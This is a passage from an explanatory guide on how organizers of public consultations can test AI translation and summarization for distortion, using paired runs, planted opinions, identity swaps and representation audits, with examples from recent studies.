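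That invented gap of eight points is larger than a real gap that Anthropic highlights. Financial independence was the main wish of 15% of East Asian respondents, compared with about 10% worldwide. Anthropic notes that people in East Asia often linked it to family obligations, and describes a Korean user who needed money for their parents' retirement. None of the nine categories is specifically about family. The Korean user's wish to care for their parents could therefore count as a wish for money, while a Mexican engineer's wish to play with their children counts as a wish for time.

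The wishes with the clearest regional patterns may still reflect real differences. Entrepreneurship was most popular in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, and Latin America and the Caribbean, where people described AI as a way to start a business without outside funding. People in these regions speak many languages, so a quirk in how Claude reads one language would not easily produce the pattern. Reclassifying the interviews with more than one wish allowed per interview would show how much the pattern depends on the single-category rule.

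### When a model's own answers change with the language

Tests of models' own political answers give another reason to suspect that coding depends on language. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that yields economic and social scores. Each model answered every statement four times in English, Spanish and French. The researchers submitted the statements one at a time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

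Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five ranked in the opposite order in Spanish or French from their order in English, depending on the language and the score. Some of these pairs had been almost level in English, so their order meant little. Other shifts were large. On the economic score, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-3.5 went from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, while GPT-5.2 went from −5.7 to −7.4 and Qwen-2.5 hardly moved.

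When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions of the questionnaire, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained, so the official translations were not the main cause. They also cite a study by Weeber and others that used statements from voting advice websites in five Western European languages and found very few differences. The size of the effect therefore depends on the models and the questions.

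These results are only indirect evidence about how Claude codes interviews. The five models did not include Claude, and they were tested in only three languages. More importantly, answering a political question differs from interpreting someone else's answer. A model that gives more left-wing answers in French may still correctly classify a French speaker as right-wing, just as an analyst can accurately record opinions they don't share. The shifts also had no common direction, so they give no reason to expect Claude to make French speakers look more positive rather than less.

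A model's leanings are most likely to matter when the text is ambiguous. If a teacher in Lyon says that AI is useful but worries her, either a 4 or a 5 could be justified, and the model has to rely on a default. If that default varies by language, the errors will be concentrated in the borderline interviews that have the most effect on the published percentages.

A more direct test is to give the classifier the same text in several languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Anthropic checked the labels in its July 2026 study of Claude's values with manual review and with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out some language bias. Those labels described the values in Claude's replies, so the check doesn't show how accurately Claude rates people's attitudes to AI.

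## How to test translation and summarization for distortion

Organizers can test for distortion before they publish. Each processing step needs its own test, because errors in either translation or summarization can make the final summary wrong even if the other step is done perfectly. Most of the examples below assume a consultation on AI in schools with 10,000 comments, 1,000 of them in Portuguese.

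### Reading originals beside translations

The most direct way to test translation is to have someone who knows both languages compare a random sample of originals with their translations. The reviewer should check whether each translation keeps the main claim, the direction of the opinion and any conditions. For the mother in Porto, the translation should still include "until my daughter can write a text on her own".

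The sample has to be large enough to catch uncommon errors. If an error affects 2% of translations, each one has a 98% chance of being free of it, and *n* of them have a 0.98ⁿ chance of all being free of it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that figure has to fall to 5%:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

The reviewer therefore has to read about 149 translations, which takes five hours at two minutes each. The sample hardly needs to be larger for a consultation with 100,000 Portuguese comments than for one with 1,000. But every language needs its own sample, so 30 languages would take about 150 hours. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the error every time. A reviewer who overlooks half the cases has to read 299 translations.

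Smaller samples can make translation look more reliable than it is. For *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, fluent speakers rated 78 machine-translated documents, about ten in each of eight languages. They judged that 86% kept all the meaning, 14% lost some nuance and none was seriously wrong. The overall rate of serious errors is therefore probably below 4%, but the rate for a single language with ten documents could still be as high as 26%.

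Organizers should also compare error rates between groups of participants. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* found that translation quality differed between parties for most language pairs, even after adjusting for speech topic. A random sample may contain few people from a small group, so the reviewer may need to read extra comments from that group.

Some teams can check translations with little extra work. In *FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming contests, about 17% of the long questionnaire answers contained text that wasn't in English. Bilingual team members reviewed the machine translations, and researchers could read key passages alongside the originals. *RealityTest* (2026) compared ratings from participants who took a translated survey with ratings from those who took it in English. Such ratings can reveal clumsy translation, but participants who never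 see the original can't notice a mistranslation that reads smoothly.

### Running the analysis twice

Checking a sample of translations shows how often they are wrong, but not whether the errors change the finding. To find out, an organizer can run the same analysis on the originals and on the translations, then compare the conclusions. This requires a model that works well in the original languages.

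Suppose a model sorts the 1,000 Portuguese comments into support and objection twice, with these results:

| | Translation read as objection | Translation read as support |
|---|---|---|
| Original read as objection | 360 | 40 |
| Original read as support | 10 | 590 |

The model counted 400 objections in the originals and 370 in the translations. It changed its answer on 50 comments, and 40 of these changes were towards support. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times. A bilingual reviewer can read those 50 comments to find out why the answers changed. The organizer should also run the originals a second time, because a model may change its answers even when the text stays the same.

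Researchers have used paired tests for years. *No Longer Lost in Translation* (De Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher, 2018) compared human and machine translations of European Parliament speeches and concluded that Google Translate was good enough for comparisons based on word counts. Such comparisons ignore word order, so mistakes that would reverse a comment's meaning may not affect them. In *SWARM*, switching from translations to originals changed models' scores for detecting propaganda by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

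The comparison has to use the same comments in both versions. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) tested software that detects moral values in text. The software scored 0.320 on machine-translated sentences and 0.254 on sentences originally in English, but 54% of the translated sentences expressed a value, compared with 28% of the English ones. When the researchers matched the two sets on how many values their sentences contained, the translated set's advantage disappeared.

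A paired test requires roughly one extra run of the analysis, plus time to read the comments that changed. It misses mistakes that occur in both versions. If the model labels the Porto father's *Era só o que faltava!* ("That's all we need!") as enthusiastic in both Portuguese and translation, his comment won't be among the 50. In the debates that Cunningham and colleagues studied, speakers of languages with less text online fared worse in both versions, so agreement between the versions would not have shown that either was fair.

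### Planting known opinions

To look for omissions, an organizer can add invented comments to a copy of the data and check whether their content reaches the summary. For example, the organizer could take 1,000 real comments and add three opinions that nobody had expressed, with different numbers of comments for each:

| Planted opinion | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools should publish teachers' prompts | 5 comments | 20 | 80 |
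| Companies should pay pupils for their data | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Schools should switch AI off on Fridays | 80 | 5 | 20 |

Rotating the numbers matters because some opinions are more memorable than others. If the Friday ban appears in the summary with only five comments but the proposal about prompts needs 80, the model is responding to content as well as frequency. If all three opinions appear with 80 comments and none appears with 20, the minimum share of comments an opinion needs to be included is probably between about 2% and 7%.

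The same method can test for a language penalty. The organizer plants an opinion in Portuguese in one copy and plants it the same number of times in English in another. If only the English version reaches the summary, the language is the likely reason, although the organizer would need several runs to rule out chance. The organizer could also include a condition in the planted comments, such as the Porto mother's, to see whether the summary keeps it.

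A person should read the results, since automatic scores can miss omissions. In the toy debate by Cunningham and colleagues, a summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71 on BERTScore, higher than the legitimate paraphrase.

Writing 80 versions of each opinion by hand would take a day or two. Language models could write them faster, but might make them so alike that they are too easy to group. Real minority comments are often vaguer than planted ones, so a summarizer that omits the planted comments will almost certainly omit real ones, and one that passes the test may still do so. No published consultation seems to have used this test, so organizers would have to set their own pass mark.

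### Repeating runs and shuffling comments

A published summary is usually one of many that the same model could have written. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) had GPT-5.4 list the topics in 915 reader comments in each of ten runs. The overlap between two lists, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of topics on both lists divided by the number on either), averaged 0.57. Two lists of 24 topics with that overlap would share about 17, so about seven topics on each would be missing from the other.

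A model can summarize the same comments differently each time, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimize random variation. In a pilot for *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), eight models each summarized the same comments five times at that setting. Between 0% and 44% of the repeated summaries were identical, depending on the model. Their meaning varied much less than their wording or reading level, so many of the differences may be harmless.

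An organizer could make ten summaries, shuffling the comments each time, and note which points appear in all of them. A point that appears in six of the ten would have about a 40% chance of being missing from a single published summary. If shuffled runs differ more from each other than runs with a fixed order do, comment order is affecting the result. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, but people only have to read ten short texts.

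Consistent results can still be wrong. When Najera and colleagues had four models sort comments into the experts' categories ten times each, a model's accuracy typically varied by no more than three percentage points between runs. But some models were much less accurate than others. Someone who only repeated the weakest model's analysis would have thought it reliable, unless they also ran a second model and saw that the results disagreed.

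### Changing who wrote the comment

A summarizer might also treat identical arguments differently depending on who makes them. To test this, researchers keep a comment's text fixed, change the stated age, sex or party of its author, and compare the summaries.

*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a 2025 study of 10,000 comments to US federal agencies, tested models that had passed the government's security certification by having them summarize each comment first without any details about its author and then with different ages, genders, education levels, political affiliations and locations. Gendered phrases such as "She urges" appeared only when the author was described as a woman, the strength of the wording varied ("strategic flaw" in one summary, "incoherence" in another), and the framing shifted with political affiliation. On an index where 1 means that these details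 make no difference, the models averaged below 0.5.

That average measures how much summaries change, so the study's interpretation that citizens are represented "at less than half of parity" doesn't show that half their input was lost. The published abstract describes the results as "initial testing" and gives no separate scores for age, gender or party. It also doesn't report how much the summaries varied when the author's details stayed the same, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

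Kim and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had eight models summarize 182 federal comments under 32 identities, producing over 106,000 summaries. Each comment began with a sentence such as "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a financial analyst." Gender had no detectable effect on the summaries' similarity to the original, tone, length or reading level. The effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names.

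Occupation was the exception. When the supposed author was a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, summaries were about 1% less similar in meaning to the original, and their reading level was 0.7 school grades lower. All eight models showed the difference in similarity. In one extreme case, a model summarized a comment in detail when no author was given, but reduced the same comment attributed to a street vendor to "No further substantive feedback was provided."

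Part of the average difference could come from the labels themselves. The reading-level formula counts syllables, and "financial analyst" has six while "street vendor" has three. If a 100-word summary mentions the occupation once, the three extra syllables raise its score by about 0.35 grades. A mention of street vending could also make a summary less similar to a comment about environmental rules. Organizers who use this test should delete names and occupations from the summaries before scoring them.

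The choice of label also affects the test's results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which different signals of the same group, such as a name or a dialect, had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses. Another study it cites changed only the names on job, loan and medical applications, and none of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. Organizers should therefore use several names or descriptions for each group.

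Because the text stays fixed, the test can't detect bias against the way people write, such as neglect of comments in dialect or in a second language. A small version with 200 comments, four identities and two runs each needs 1,600 summaries, which software can produce and compare cheaply. Where the author's identity isn't part of the argument, organizers can also remove it before giving the comment to the model.

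### Auditing who is represented

A summary can pass these tests and still include nothing that expresses a large group's concern. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) developed an audit for a similar problem in *Question the Questions*. In deliberative polls, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. The audit measures how well the chosen questions represent the participants.

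As in *Generative Social Choice*, a group deserves a place on the list if it has at least *n*/*k* members, where *n* is the number of participants and *k* the number of places. The list fails if such a group exists and some participant proposed an alternative question that suits the whole group better. More precisely, every member must value the alternative more than any member values their favourite question on the list:

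min over the group of *u*ᵢ(alternative) > max over the group of *v*ᵢ(list)

Here *u*ᵢ is how much person *i* values a question, and *v*ᵢ is how much they value the best question on the list. The audit estimates both by using embeddings to measure how similar a question is to the one the person proposed.

Suppose eight people share four places for questions, so any two of them are entitled to one. Person A, the Porto mother, asked, "Will children learn to write before they use AI?"

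| Person | Best question on the list | The mother's question |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| E to H | 0.80 or more | 0.40 or less |

The algorithm tries each value in the middle column as a cutoff and counts the people who value their best listed question at or below the cutoff and the alternative above it. A cutoff of 0.50 gives A, B and C, while 0.75 gives A, B and D. No cutoff gives more than three. A, B, C and D all prefer the mother's question, but they don't count as one group because C values it at 0.70, less than the 0.75 that D gives a question on the list.

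The algorithm repeats this for every question that participants proposed and keeps the largest group it finds. The score is the size of that group divided by *n*/*k*, here 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. Lower scores are better, and any score below 1 passes. A faster version sorts the participants first, then finds the largest group for each question in a single pass.

De and colleagues applied the audit to 12 panels from three deliberations about American democracy and AI. They compared the questions moderators chose with random choices, questions written by GPT-4o, and the best possible selection of participants' own questions.

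| How the questions were chosen | Average score | Range across panels | Panels with a score above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average of 100 lists) | 1.25 | 1.08–1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| By moderators | 1.10 | 0.74–2.23 | 6 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 lists) | 0.82 | 0.55–1.05 | 3 |
| Written by GPT-4o (best of 100 lists) | 0.44 | 0.28–0.58 | 0 |
| Participants' own, selected by optimization | 0.37 | 0.24–0.53 | 0 |

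The moderators' worst result came from a 2023 forum on chatbots, where 293 participants shared 11 places for questions. A group of about 27 people was therefore large enough to deserve a question, but the moderators' score of 2.23 corresponds to a neglected group of about 60. Three of their other failures were narrow, with scores of 1.05 or less.

GPT-4o's average list scored better than the moderators' in 10 of the 12 panels, although the margin was tiny in two of them. Generating 100 lists and using the audit to pick the best one improved scores much more than simply using the model. Compared with that best list, the optimized selection of participants' own questions scored better in six panels, including the four largest, tied in three and scored worse in three, so organizers don't necessarily have to replace people's words to represent them well.

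The last two rows of the table have an advantage because the researchers chose those lists using the same score they then used to evaluate them. The optimized selections still passed when the researchers rescored them with two other embedding models. A bigger limitation is that nobody asked participants which questions they preferred. A parent who asked about cost might care more about someone else's question on privacy. Moderators may also have passed over popular questions that the experts couldn't answer.

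The forums on AI included people from countries including Brazil, Germany, India and Saudi Arabia, but the results aren't broken down by language. If an embedding sorts questions partly by language, the audit may wrongly treat Portuguese speakers as a group with a shared concern, or miss a concern they share with German speakers.

An organizer could use the same audit on a summary by treating its sentences as the list and participants' comments as the alternatives. Unlike Mahajan's coverage score, the audit identifies a specific group and a comment that would have represented that group better. It does not protect groups smaller than *n*/*k*. The audit takes little computation, and the researchers have built it into an online platform that organizers have used in more than 50 countries.

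### Why a language model is a weak sole judge

Asking a second language model to check the summary against the comments is faster than most of these tests. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* trained a model to do this on thousands of human ratings, but its ratings matched people's much less closely on new topics.

The danger is greatest when the summarizer and the judge misunderstand the same language in the same way. Suppose the summarizer misreads 50 of the 1,000 Portuguese comments. A judge that misreads 5% of comments, independently of the summarizer, could detect about 47 of the 50 mistakes. A judge that misreads the same 50 comments in the same way would detect none of the mistakes and report perfect accuracy. Using a model from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

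*Same violence, different answer* (2026) uses a safer arrangement. It examined how AI systems respond, in nine languages, to women who describe controlling partners. Two models from different developers scored the responses first, to prevent either from favouring its own developer's system. Native speakers with experience of the subject then scored about 15% of the responses without knowing which system had written them. Agreement on the main measure was 0.90 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 between languages, so an organizer who reported only the overall figure would hide the lower agreement in the weakest language.

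For a consultation, native speakers could label about 100 comments in each language before seeing the model's answers. The comments should include sarcasm, polite refusals and regional words, since different models are likely to make the same mistakes on these. Labeling takes a few hours per language, and comparing the labels with the model's answers shows where its judgment needs human review.

### What an organizer should publish

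Outsiders can repeat these tests only if they have the material. No international standard for AI tools in public deliberation exists yet, as Weinberg points out, so organizers have to decide what to release. Weinberg wants them to document how they made the summary and publish assessments of its accuracy.

The most useful thing to publish is the original comments alongside their translations, but privacy sometimes prevents this. *Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (2025) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in which GPT-4o translated the open-ended answers and helped sort them into categories. To protect respondents, the researchers published only the categories, so outsiders can't check either step. In such cases, an organizer could let independent reviewers read the originals under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rates they find.

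Comments that are already public are easier to share. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of how the US Environmental Protection Agency responds to comments, released its samples with only the comments' public ID numbers. Anyone can look up the text, but the dataset doesn't repeat people's names. The paper also lists checks that its authors had not run, including a comparison with a different kind of model.

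Organizers should publish their prompts, because a small instruction can change the result. *FAIR* published the wording that told its model to translate without summarizing, rewriting or expanding. Organizers should also report the exact model version and the date, and keep the raw outputs, because companies withdraw old models. One model that Kim and colleagues had planned to test became unavailable while they were collecting data, and they had to replace it.

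Organizers should also publish the statements and themes they discarded, and explain why and at what stage they discarded each one, so that outsiders can see where an objection disappeared. If publication could inflame a conflict, as the organizers of the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues feared, an independent auditor could hold the full list instead.

Finally, the organizer should report results separately for each language, along with the number of participants, the number of translations reviewed and the errors found. If only four people wrote in a language, publishing their answers separately might identify them, so the organizer may have to combine those answers with another group's. The organizer should still report that those four took part and whether anyone who reads their language checked the translation.
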